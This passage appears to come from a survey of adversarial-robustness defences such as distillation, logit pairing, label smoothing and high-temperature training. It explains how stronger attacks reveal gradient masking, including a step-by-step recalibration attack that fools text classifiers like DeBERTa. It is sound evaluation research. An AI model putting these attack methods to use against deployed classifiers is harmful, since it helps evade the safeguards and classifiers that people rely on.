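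They also applied the term to some adversarial training. When they trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15, direct FGSM with a budget of 0.3 succeeded 10.12% of the time, while FGSM through a substitute succeeded 38.54% of the time. The direct attack had full access to the network but still missed many adversarial examples that the substitute found. When they trained with a budget of 0.3, both rates were below 1.5%. They concluded that defences against larger changes were more promising. But both tests used only single-step attacks, and PGD later broke the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues completely.

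The survey generalises this lesson to say that a transfer attack can evade any defence that disrupts the search for adversarial examples without correcting the model's errors. This is a good rule of thumb, but it isn't guaranteed, because the substitute must make some of the same mistakes as the target. A failed transfer may only mean that the two networks differ.

### The revised version

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted both criticisms. They wrote that the original defence had destroyed the gradients that attacks such as FGSM and JSMA need, rather than reducing the model's error. Their revision keeps the temperature at 1 throughout, which removes the cause of the inflated logits.

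Papernot and McDaniel now use the first network to measure uncertainty. They run it 20 times on each training image with dropout, which switches off some of its units at random each time, and measure how much the logits vary. The second network has an extra "outlier" class. If σ is an image's uncertainty and σ_max is the largest in the training set, the image's new label gives 0.9 × σ/σ_max to the outlier class and the rest to the correct class. An image with half the maximum uncertainty gets 0.45 for the outlier class and 0.55 for the correct class. They also add a term to the training loss, based on the difference between logits, that is intended to help against very small changes.

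A defended network can now respond acceptably to an adversarial example by either giving the original class or rejecting the image as an outlier. On unmodified MNIST images, the defended network was 97.28% accurate, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network, and it rejected fewer than 1% of the images. It handled a large share of the FGSM-type and JSMA examples correctly when the L2 norm of the change was below 4. An optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's work still evaded it at some settings.

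Papernot and McDaniel also checked for gradient masking by transferring attacks from defended and undefended substitutes. These attacks produced error rates similar to those of direct attacks. The original defence, by contrast, had stopped direct FGSM but failed against transferred attacks. This is reasonable evidence that the revised defence relies less on making gradients useless to an attacker. It is weaker evidence of robustness, because an attack designed against the outlier class and the new training loss might do better than the three standard attacks they used. They tested only on MNIST and described the evaluation as preliminary.

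## Logit pairing, logit squeezing and label smoothing

Defensive distillation makes a network's logits very large. Logit pairing, logit squeezing and label smoothing instead change the training loss to keep the logits small or make them similar. Networks trained with these methods also looked robust under short PGD attacks, but most of that robustness disappeared when researchers gave PGD more steps, larger steps or better starting points.

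### Adversarial logit pairing

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to put an image and its adversarial version in the same class. It gives the network no reason to treat the two as more alike than any other two images of that class. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a term that does:

J + λ · (1/m) · Σ ‖z(xᵢ) − z(x̃ᵢ)‖².

Here J is the usual adversarial training loss, m is the number of images in the batch, x̃ᵢ is the adversarial version of image xᵢ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the logits are (2, 1, −1) for an image and (1, 1.5, −1) for its adversarial version, the squared differences sum to 1.25, so with λ = 0.5 this pair contributes 0.625.

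Their main result was for ImageNet, with a budget of 16 on the 8-bit scale. A network trained on a mixture of clean and PGD-attacked images had an accuracy of 3.9% under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 27.9% with logit pairing. All the attacks were targeted, and none took more than ten steps.

As a control, Kannan and colleagues also paired the logits of randomly chosen clean images, which usually belong to different classes. This "clean logit pairing" greatly raised accuracy under PGD on two benchmarks, which surprised them because it should not teach a network anything about adversarial examples. They suspected that it worked by making the logits smaller, so they tried penalising their size directly, which they called logit squeezing. On MNIST, a network trained with logit squeezing on noisy images had 86.4% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial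 training, which takes far more computation.

The success of the control could have alerted researchers to a problem with the pairing term. Halving all the logits cuts this term to a quarter without changing any predictions, so a network can reduce it without becoming more robust.

### More steps, larger steps and more starts

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Accuracy fell significantly when they raised the number of PGD steps from 20, the default in the released code, to 100. They then ran their own version of PGD for up to 1,000 steps. This attack made the network predict a randomly chosen target class for 98.6% of images, and the network classified only 0.6% correctly. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

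Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that the published figures came from different networks, which they had not released. The 0.6% therefore refutes the claim of robustness for the released network, but not for the one that produced the 27.9%.

Engstrom and colleagues also criticised the training procedure. In the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues, the network learns only from the worst images an attacker can find. Kannan and colleagues also trained on clean images, and generated the adversarial ones with targeted attacks. A targeted attack lowers the loss for one wrong class, so it may not find the highest loss for the true class.

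To see why PGD needed so many steps, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images along two directions, the sign of the gradient and a random direction. Logit pairing sometimes lowered the loss close to the image and made the surface around it bumpier. PGD took longer to cross this region than it did on an undefended network, but at the full budget accuracy fell to roughly zero on both networks.

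Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested all three of the 2018 methods on 1,000 images from each of three benchmarks, including Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. They first searched for a good step size and number of steps, then restarted the attack many times from random points. The budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 16 on the 8-bit scale for the others, which is twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10. These are the accuracies that remained:

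| Benchmark and training | Standard PGD | Longer PGD, larger steps | The same with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
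| Tiny ImageNet, released logit-pairing network | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

On MNIST, the standard attack used 40 steps of 0.01, and the strongest used 200 steps of about 0.2 from each of 10,000 starting points. On the other benchmarks, the standard attack used 10 steps of 2 brightness levels, and the strongest used 400 steps of 4 levels, with 100 restarts. The squeezed CIFAR-10 network and the released Tiny ImageNet network appeared more robust than the adversarially trained ones under the standard attack, but less robust under the strongest.

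The restarts on MNIST took up to 50,000 times the computation of the standard attack. A single long run failed on 39.0% of images for the squeezed network, but other starting points led to adversarial examples for most of these, at least 34% of all images.

Mosbach and colleagues showed this directly by recording the final loss of all 10,000 runs on individual digits. With ten classes, a loss above −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, guarantees a wrong answer, because the true class then has a probability below 0.1 and some other class must have a higher one. For some digits, PGD on the clean-pairing network raised the loss above this threshold only from certain starting points. By contrast, when Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD on their own networks, the final losses were all close together.

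### What remained of logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing did better than the two methods that need less computation when Mosbach and colleagues trained it themselves. On CIFAR-10, adding it to training on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 7.3% to 10.5%. On MNIST, it raised accuracy from 88.2% to 89.9% with the same mix, but lowered it from 88.0% to 85.7% when all the training images were adversarial. With 1,000 test images, each MNIST figure has a sampling error of about one percentage point, so these differences are weak evidence that pairing helps or hurts on MNIST.

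On Tiny ImageNet, adding logit pairing to full adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 0.2 points and lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 4.2 points. Pairing helped more with the half-and-half mixture, raising accuracy under attack from 9.4% to 13.5%. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether these gains are real or whether pairing just makes the loss surface harder for an attack to climb.

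They plotted the loss along two random directions and found many local maxima around images for the clean-pairing network, which is consistent with its collapse under restarts. But for an MNIST network that combined training on clean images with adversarial logit pairing, the plots showed a local maximum right at the original image, and this network kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack. The plots don't settle the question, because two directions out of 784 can show that an attack might get stuck but not whether adversarial examples exist in the others.

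### A replacement for adversarial training?

In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) argued that logit squeezing and label smoothing could match or even beat adversarial training without generating any adversarial examples.

They started from the ratio of the margin to the L1 norm of its gradient, which estimates the smallest budget that changes the prediction. They measured both quantities and found that adversarial training reduces the margin but reduces the gradient much more, so the ratio goes up. Adversarial training also makes the logits smaller, so they asked whether shrinking the logits directly would have the same effect on the gradient.

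Their version of logit squeezing adds β‖Z‖ to the training loss, where ‖Z‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared logits in the batch.

Rescaling the logits leaves the ratio unchanged, so the penalties can only help if training also changes the network in some other way. On their own, they didn't help. Shafahi and colleagues had to add random Gaussian noise to the training images as well, as Kannan and colleagues had done. These are their MNIST results with a budget of 0.3, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and α is the amount of smoothing:

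| Training | Unmodified images | PGD, 40 steps | PGD transferred from an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only, σ = 0.5 | 99.09% | 11.24% | 89.44% |
| Label smoothing only, α = 0.75 | 99.37% | 0.00% | 21.26% |
| Label smoothing and noise | 99.23% | 78.35% | 88.83% |
| Logit squeezing (β = 2) and noise | 99.21% | 79.13% | 89.47% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 93.20% | 96.81% |

The network trained with logit squeezing but no noise also had 0.00% accuracy under PGD, though its training had partly failed and it got only 64.14% of unmodified digits right.

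The last column suggests that noise and the penalties have different effects. Noise alone accounts for practically all the resistance to transferred perturbations. Adding a penalty raised accuracy under direct PGD by almost 70 points but barely changed the transfer results. That pattern would fit if the penalties mostly made the network's own gradients less useful to an attacker, although the transferred attack may have been too weak to reveal a real improvement.

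The CIFAR-10 results looked better still. Against 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8, the best squeezed network in the main comparison was 52.55% accurate, compared with 45.84% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. It was also more accurate on unmodified images (92.68% versus 87.25%).

Shafahi and colleagues checked for gradient masking in a similar squeezed network, trained with more noise. Its accuracy fell only from 52.3% to 49.86% when they increased the number of random starts to nine. When they ran PGD on the margin instead of the cross-entropy loss and raised the number of steps from 20 to 1,000, accuracy fell from 49.73% to 40.94%. They described both declines as slight, but conceded in their appendix that under such strong attacks the network was less robust than the adversarially trained one, which contradicts the claim that squeezing beats adversarial training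 on CIFAR-10.

They also plotted the loss around eight images and took its smoothness as evidence against masking. But the same network's accuracy fell by almost nine points when the attack used more steps, so a smooth plot is no more conclusive than a bumpy one. They varied the number of restarts and steps separately, whereas Mosbach and colleagues combined the two to lower the accuracy of their squeezed networks. Those networks used a different penalty strength and amount of noise, so we can't assume the 1.7% applies to this one.

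On CIFAR-100, the squeezed network's accuracy fell from 37.08% against 7 steps of PGD to 26.00% against 200, while an adversarially trained network's fell from 20.08% to 16.50%. The squeezed network stayed ahead, but the comparison favoured it because the other network had trained against only two steps of PGD.

Lee, Bae and Yoon (2021), in *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness*, concluded that combining smoothing with noise does not make a network more robust. They observed that the loss of a robust model has little curvature, and used this to propose a new measure of robustness and a check for obfuscated gradients based on black-box attacks. Some of the false defences scored up to 32% lower on the new measure than on earlier ones. This is a difference between measures, not necessarily a 32-point drop in accuracy under attack.

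### How label smoothing limits the logits

Label smoothing is common in ordinary training to keep networks from becoming overconfident. With K classes and a smoothing factor α, each wrong class gets a label of α/K and the true class gets 1 − α + α/K. For ten classes and α = 0.9, the labels are 0.09 for each wrong class and 0.19 for the true class.

The training loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal these labels. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is e to the power of the difference between their logits, so the true logit should exceed each wrong one by

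ln(0.19/0.09) ≈ 0.75.

With ordinary labels there is no such ideal gap, because a larger lead always lowers the loss a little further. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, show what stops the growth. If Mⱼ is the true class's lead over wrong class j, the smoothed loss is

(α/K) · Σ Mⱼ + ln(1 + Σ e^(−Mⱼ)).

The logarithm is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which falls as the leads grow. The sum in front of the logarithm rises as the leads grow, and the two terms balance at the ideal gap. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the logits ranged roughly from −0.08 to 0.7 with α = 0.9, close to the prediction, and from −5 to 15 without smoothing.

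A perfectly fitted network with α = 0.9 therefore gives the true class a probability of only 0.19. If an attacker swapped that probability with a wrong class's 0.09, the cross-entropy loss would rise only from 1.66 to 2.41, so the loss surface is nearly flat for an attack that follows it.

### What broke a smoothed network

Fu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with label smoothing alone, without noise or adversarial examples. Under 20 steps of PGD, the defence began to work at smoothing factors above about 0.3 and was strongest at 0.9. They then compared this network with one trained against PGD, using a budget of 8/255:

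| Attack | Label smoothing, α = 0.9 | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD on the margin, 20 steps | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| MultiTargeted, 18 restarts | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD on the margin from diversified starts, 20 restarts | 0.15% | 49.13% |

MultiTargeted aims at a different wrong class in each run, and the diversified starts are points chosen to give varied logits. Almost none of the smoothed network's apparent robustness was real, although it scored far higher than the PGD-trained network under standard PGD and was also more accurate on unmodified images. The PGD-trained network lost only about two points between standard PGD and the strongest attack.

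Small logits can turn the cross-entropy gradient in the wrong direction, but they don't seem to be the whole problem. The signs of the margin's gradient don't depend on the scale of the logits, so switching to the margin should have fixed a problem caused only by their small scale. Instead, the switch lowered accuracy by less than one point, from 74.83% to 74.10%.

Changing the starting points reduced accuracy to 0.15% with the same number and size of steps. Part of this drop came from making 20 attempts instead of one. But the network still classified 25.02% of images correctly under MultiTargeted, which made 18 attempts from random points, so the choice of starting points probably mattered too. Auto-PGD kept the cross-entropy loss and the small logits but still reduced accuracy to 6.86%, using steps that start large and adapt during the attack. The main obstacle therefore seems to be how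 the logits vary around each image, not their overall scale.

Other results from Fu and colleagues support this. FGSM's single full-size step was more effective against the smoothed network than PGD's 20 small steps, which suggests that the small steps got stuck near the image. They also ran Carlini and Wagner's original L2 attack, which can start outside the budget. The smoothed network's accuracy was 37.83% when the attack started from the image itself and 8.49% when it started from a completely black image. For the PGD-trained network, the starting point changed the result by only about one percentage point.

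Label smoothing may also make it harder to choose a target. Its ideal output puts every wrong class the same 0.75 below the correct one, so the class ranked second at the original image may not be the easiest to reach. This would help explain why trying the classes one by one worked better than following the margin. Fu and colleagues say they did not find the underlying reason for the effect.

A transfer attack confirmed that the smoothed network still had adversarial examples. PGD images computed on an ordinary network lowered its accuracy to 8.15%, while the PGD-trained network kept 85.15%. Fu and colleagues nevertheless suggested label smoothing as a quick and easy defence where a low level of protection is enough. This is hard to reconcile with the transfer result, since an attacker could train an ordinary network and use it to attack the smoothed one without access to its weights.

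These findings don't mean that label smoothing always masks gradients. In the MNIST experiments of Shafahi and colleagues, PGD attacks easily succeeded against smoothed networks trained without noise. Fu and colleagues reported 99.03% accuracy for a smoothed MNIST network, but only under FGSM. Whether PGD gets stuck evidently depends on the data, network, budget and step size as well as the labels.

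### Smoothing combined with adversarial training

Naseer and colleagues used one-step training with strong smoothing to raise accuracy under PGD from zero to about 75%. They gave the true class a label of 0.25, added random noise of up to six times the budget to each image, took one FGSM step and clipped the result back to the budget. When they trained with ten steps instead of one, the masking largely disappeared.

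They then attacked the smoothed networks with a method that takes its direction partly from a second network, one without gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 72.9% under 100 steps of PGD and 29.7% under the guided attack. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 39.5% to 1.6%. Feature scattering and adversarial mixup, two published defences that also use strong label smoothing, fell from above 40% accuracy to below 2% on CIFAR-100.

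In adversarial training with several steps, by contrast, strong label smoothing neither masked the gradients nor made much difference to robustness. Naseer and colleagues trained networks with the method of Mądry and colleagues and with TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and adversarial images. Under the guided attack, smoothing the true class's label to 0.5 changed CIFAR-10 accuracy from 44.0% to 44.7% for the first method and from 52.8% to 51.9% for TRADES. Naseer and colleagues also cite earlier work by Pang and colleagues, who found that moderate smoothing helps adversarial training and excessive smoothing harms it.

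Soft labels that reflect similarities between classes might help more than label smoothing, which treats all wrong classes alike. A picture of a car, for example, looks more like a truck than like a frog. Chen and Lee (2021), in *LTD*, proposed low temperature distillation, which takes its labels from a teacher network trained on unmodified images. They raise the teacher's temperature slightly so that its labels show some of these similarities. The student then trains on adversarial examples. Its own temperature stays at 1 during and after training, so its logits don't grow as they do in defensive distillation.

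They measured robustness with AutoAttack, which includes Auto-PGD and an attack that uses no gradients. These are their CIFAR-10 results for TRADES with different teacher temperatures:

| Labels | Unmodified images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Teacher, T = 1 | 84.51% | 54.38% |
| Teacher, T = 5 | 86.20% | 55.09% |
| Teacher, T = 10 | 84.72% | 53.56% |
| Teacher, T = 12 | 77.45% | 43.85% |
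| Teacher, T = 15 | 94.72% | 0.00% |

The best setting added about two points and also improved accuracy on unmodified images, which most defences reduce. More than half of the gain was present at T = 1, where the teacher's labels are close to ordinary ones, so the similarities between classes may not be the main reason. The figure for ordinary labels comes from a public leaderboard, so differences in training could account for some of the gap.

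Chen and Lee also combined their labels with a stronger form of adversarial training that perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs. On the same architecture, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 56.17% to 56.90%. Their headline figure of 58.19% comes from a larger network. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose more, from 28.86% to 31.13%. These gains are modest, but unlike those of logit squeezing, they appear under a strong attack, so they are more likely to be real.

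In the last row of the table (T = 15), the network looked almost perfectly robust to the attack used during training, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero. A fixed student temperature, which Chen and Lee had argued prevents gradient masking, did so in their results only when the teacher's temperature was low. At high temperatures the teacher's labels become nearly uniform, much like strong label smoothing, so a student that matches them must have very small logits.

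*In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2023) reports that label smoothing also makes BERT and similar language models significantly more robust to several popular text attacks and reduces overconfident errors on adversarial examples. Part of this improvement could come from lower confidence and not from better predictions, since Raina and colleagues found that extremely low confidence can itself raise a text classifier's accuracy under attack.

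## High-temperature training and miscalibrated text classifiers

In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification and Adversarial Robustness*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained an image classifier at a high temperature and then set the temperature to 1, as in defensive distillation, but used ordinary labels and no teacher network. When trained at a temperature of 100, the classifier had 94.29% accuracy under PGD, almost as high as on unmodified images. A year earlier, Raina and colleagues had found that extremely confident text classifiers lose most of their apparent robustness when the attacker first rescales the logits.

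### Image classifiers trained at temperatures up to 100

Xuan and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a common convolutional network, from scratch at eight temperatures from 0.1 to 100. They then attacked each network at temperature 1 with a max-norm budget of 8/255. One attack was PGD with 20 steps. The other was Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W), which normally works on differences between logits. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

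| Training temperature | Unmodified images | PGD, 20 steps | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.05% | 0% | 27.79% |
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

Both attacks had the same budget, so the worst-case accuracy of the network trained at temperature 100 is at most 37.32%. PGD must have missed adversarial examples for at least 57% of the test images.

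Even 37.32% is probably far too high. At a training temperature of 1, C&W left 19.19% accuracy on an undefended network that PGD broke completely. The gap was wider for a vision transformer the team fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which had 31.69% accuracy under C&W and 0% under PGD. An attack this weak can't show that the rise from 19.19% to 43.35% is real robustness. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a ResNet-20 classifier was still 16% accurate under an iterative attack with a budget of 255/255. That budget lets the attacker replace the image with any other, so the attack must have failed. The paper attributes the failure to gradient masking.

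The adversarially trained networks of Xuan and colleagues give another reason for doubt. A ResNet50 trained on PGD examples had 42.63% accuracy under the same 20-step attack. Adding a temperature of 70 to the clean-image part of the training loss raised this to 49.16%, though a temperature of 10 lowered it to 40.95%. It would be surprising if training with high temperature and no adversarial examples gave about twice the robustness of adversarial training.

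On CIFAR-100, accuracy on unmodified images rose from 74.58% at a training temperature of 1 to 78.27% at a temperature of 30. Gradient masking cannot explain this gain, because no attack is involved. Accuracy on images with common corruptions, such as noise and blur, rose from 46.47% to 50.17%. A high training temperature may therefore be useful even if it gives no protection against an attacker.

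### Saturation or a gradient without a direction?

Xuan and colleagues explain the PGD results by noting that the cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class by its probability. In an ordinary network, one wrong class usually stands out, so PGD mostly moves towards it. They argue that no wrong class stands out after training at a high temperature, so the gradient points towards all of them at once and has no clear direction. In support, they measured the distance between each test image's internal features and the weights for each class. As the temperature rose, the distances to the wrong classes became more alike, except at the most extreme temperatures.

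The alternative is saturation, as in defensive distillation. Xuan and colleagues argue that attacking at temperature 1 leaves the gradients "not attenuated". For a network trained at 100, the opposite is likely. Suppose the network learns to give the true class a probability of 0.99 during training, with the rest split equally among nine wrong classes. The true class then needs a lead of ln 891, or about 6.8, after the softmax has divided the logits by the training temperature. Before the division, the lead must be 6.8 times that temperature, and at temperature 1 the softmax receives all of it:

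| Training temperature | Lead over each wrong class | Wrong class's probability at temperature 1, in 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 68 | 3 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| 30 | 204 | 0 |
| 100 | 679 | 0 |

The whole gradient rounds to zero when the lead exceeds about 104. At a training temperature of 10, the gradient is tiny but still usable. This fits the ResNet50 results well, since accuracy under PGD jumps from 0.56% at temperature 10 to 91.09% at 30. The fit doesn't depend on the training probability being exactly 0.99, because any value from 0.9 to 0.99 gives a lead below 104 at temperature 10 and above it at 30.

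Saturation explains the transformer's results less well, because its accuracy under PGD was already 89.07% at a training temperature of 10. Saturation could explain this only if the true class usually had a probability above about 0.9997 during training. That is possible for a network with 98% accuracy, but the paper doesn't report those probabilities.

The missing-direction explanation also has a problem. If one wrong class is twice as probable as another during training at temperature 100, their logits differ by 100 × ln 2, or about 69. At temperature 1, the first class then has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times the weight of the second, so it dominates any gradient left after rounding. The comparison of distances doesn't address this, because Xuan and colleagues first mapped each network's values to a common range, which removed the absolute size of the differences. Later in the paper, they write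 that the gradient is small in networks trained at high temperatures, which is hard to reconcile with gradients that are not attenuated.

They say that the networks are vulnerable to targeted attacks, though they give no figures. This vulnerability is consistent with both their explanation and saturation. They take it as support for their own because a targeted attack doesn't have to move towards every wrong class at once. But saturation would also leave the networks open to targeted attacks, because when the true class has nearly all the probability and the target t has almost none, the gradient of the targeted loss is about ∇(z_y − z_t), which doesn't vanish.

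The success of targeted attacks does show that the networks are not robust. An attacker who gets a cat classified as a chosen wrong class has still made the classifier wrong, and worst-case accuracy covers every allowed change, no matter how the attacker found it. Xuan and colleagues set aside two of Croce and Hein's attacks because, they argue, these select a wrong class to aim at and so aren't truly untargeted, but the errors those attacks cause still count against untargeted robustness.

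Rerunning PGD with the logits divided by the training temperature could distinguish between the explanations. The division restores the probabilities that the network learned, so accuracy should fall sharply if saturation was the obstacle. If the wrong classes are evenly balanced, the division will not change that, and PGD should keep failing until it targets one class at a time. The paper does not report this test. The result could also be mixed, as it was for defensive distillation, where the same division made an older optimisation attack work again but not FGSM.

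### Word rankings that need no gradient

Text attacks replace words or change letters, so they can't take small steps along a gradient as PGD does. Many search by trial and error instead. TextFooler, for example, deletes each word in turn and measures how much the probability of the predicted class falls. It then replaces words with synonyms, starting with the most influential, until the prediction changes.

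Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the positive logit leads by 4 on some review. Deleting "wonderful" cuts the lead to 1, while deleting "film" cuts it only to 3.9. The probability of "positive" then depends on the logit scale:

| Logit scale | Full review | Without "wonderful" | Without "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.731 | 0.980 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
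| 0.000001 | 0.50000100 | 0.50000025 | 0.50000098 |

At a scale of 1, the attack correctly starts with "wonderful". At a scale of 100, all three probabilities round to 1 in 32-bit numbers, so the words tie and the attack tries them in an arbitrary order. Replacing a word also shows no progress unless the replacement changes the prediction or comes close to it. The attack uses no gradient, but it still relies on the differences in probability that rounding has removed.

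With only two classes, rescaling can change this kind of ranking only through rounding, because in exact arithmetic a larger fall in the lead always means a larger fall in the probability, at any scale. This may explain why low confidence disrupts the search less than high confidence. Raina and colleagues tested a model whose average confidence was 50.00007%. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.00000006 apart, so around a dozen distinct values lie between that average and an even split. The attack can still pick out the most influential words on this coarse scale.

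Raina and colleagues measured the disruption by comparing an overconfident model's word rankings with those of the same model at its normal confidence. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS, another synonym attack.

### Deliberate and accidental miscalibration

A classifier is miscalibrated if its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Raina and colleagues mainly used DeBERTa, a language model they fine-tuned to classify film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. They made overconfident and underconfident versions by changing the temperature after training, which doesn't change the predicted labels.

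Text classifiers can also become overconfident by accident. DDi, an adversarial training method from computer vision, produced text classifiers with an average confidence of 99.97%. This was traced to gradient normalisation, which divides each weight gradient by its length so that every training update has the same size. Ordinary updates shrink as the loss approaches zero, but normalised ones don't, which probably lets the logits keep growing. Adding gradient normalisation to ordinary training raised average confidence from 97.08% to 99.96%.

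An attacker can undo the miscalibration with a copy of the model:

1. Find the temperature that gives the lowest average cross-entropy loss on a set of labelled texts.
2. Divide the copy's logits by this temperature and run the attack on the copy.
3. Give the altered texts to the original model.

Any text that fools the copy also fools the original. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler and under DeepWordBug, which changes letters:

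| Model | TextFooler | TextFooler, recalibrated | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.82% | 17.80% | 20.11% | 20.05% |
| Made overconfident | 54.35% | 17.82% | 65.60% | 21.64% |
| Gradient normalisation | 47.22% | 18.79% | 59.10% | 21.11% |
| DDi adversarial training | 56.54% | 18.36% | 66.73% | 22.89% |
| PGD training with gradient normalisation | 58.02% | 17.73% | 67.02% | 25.74% |
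| Made underconfident | 20.98% | 21.89% | 32.18% | 31.52% |

Recalibration removed almost all the apparent gain in robustness from overconfidence, whether deliberate or accidental. It failed on the underconfident model because its temperature search barely changed the outputs, leaving average confidence at 50.00004%. Raina and colleagues then searched directly for the temperature at which DeepWordBug succeeded most often on a validation set. This reduced the underconfident model's accuracy to 17.82% under TextFooler and 21.98% under DeepWordBug. The direct search is much slower because it runs the attack at every temperature it tries.

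They also tried Platt scaling, a more flexible form of calibration. With it, the underconfident model had 70.33% accuracy under TextFooler, far higher than with no calibration. Unlike temperature scaling, Platt scaling can change which class has the largest logit, so a text that fools the recalibrated copy may not fool the original.

The size of the effect depends on the dataset. On AGNews, a set of news articles, overconfidence raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 31.63% to 84.79%. On a set of tweets labelled by emotion, it raised accuracy only from 5.77% to 16.62%.

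### Does a high training temperature add real robustness?

Raina and colleagues also proposed training at a high temperature as a defence. They hold that part of the gain is real because it survives recalibration. These are their Rotten Tomatoes results, including BAE, an attack that takes its replacement words from a language model:

| Attack | Trained at T = 1, recalibrated | Trained at T = 200 | Trained at T = 200, recalibrated |
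|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 32.40% | 38.87% | 35.83% |
| TextFooler | 18.79% | 56.62% | 26.83% |
| PWWS | 21.36% | 61.01% | 31.49% |
| DeepWordBug | 21.11% | 67.20% | 35.18% |

Under TextFooler, nearly four fifths of the apparent gain disappears, but eight points remain. Accuracy on unmodified reviews fell by one point.

Raina and colleagues suggest that training at a high temperature pushes the logits further apart, so an attack has to change them more. This can't explain the remaining gain by itself, because larger logits also respond more strongly to each changed word. Any real gain must come from some other change in what the model learns. They also mention evidence that higher training temperatures help vision models generalise, and they leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

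The gain also appears in other language models trained on the same reviews. At a training temperature of 100, recalibrated accuracy under TextFooler rose from 21.01% to 27.12% for BERT and from 17.01% to 23.20% for RoBERTa. Results on other datasets were mixed:

- On AGNews, a training temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.46% to 23.50%. With only 10,000 training articles, the same temperature raised it from 32.33% to 38.33%.
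- On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy moved between 18.92% and 23.46% across temperatures, compared with 20.71% at temperature 1. Repeated runs at a single temperature often varied by two or three points.
- On the tweets, a temperature of 200 raised accuracy from 6.53% to 11.82% but cost seven points on unmodified tweets.

Raina and colleagues also ran a transfer attack and concluded that transfer does not undo the gain. TextFooler examples computed on the model trained at temperature 1 left the model trained at 200 with 46.90% accuracy. But the same kind of attack left the DDi model with 52.47%, even though recalibration brought that model down to 18.36%. Since the transfer attack did not expose the DDi model's false robustness, it is little evidence that the high-temperature model's remaining gain is real.

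Recalibration rules out masking caused by the overall size of the logits, but training at a high temperature could still change how the logits respond to individual words in a way that misleads the search. The attacks also ran with their default settings, so 26.83% is still only an upper bound. Better evidence would come from tuning the temperature separately for each attack and counting a review as safe only if every attack fails on it. The tests by Raina and colleagues make a modest real gain on film reviews plausible, but they don't support a general claim.

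Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, compared high-temperature training with six other defences and ranked it first on four text classification datasets. On the same film reviews, with a training temperature of 10, DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 9.94% to 47.84%. They used the attack's default settings and describe no recalibration. With recalibration, Raina and colleagues measured only 23.23% at the same training temperature. Much of the 47.84% is probably an artefact of the logit scale, though the difference between the two figures doesn't show exactly how much, because the undefended models in the two studies also differ.

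Wang and Lin treat needing more queries per attack as another sign of robustness. For BGE-M3, a newer language model, high-temperature training raised TextFooler's average on the film reviews from 94 queries to 171. An attack that tries words in a poor order would also need more queries, so the increase doesn't distinguish robustness from masking either.

They also introduced a variant that adds half the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its uncertainty, to the temperature of 10. With two classes, the entropy is at most ln 2, so the temperature only ranges from 10 to about 10.35. The variant's accuracy under TextFooler was 49.44%, a gain of 1.6 points, but such a small adjustment may not have caused the gain.

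## Adversarial training that weakens its own attack

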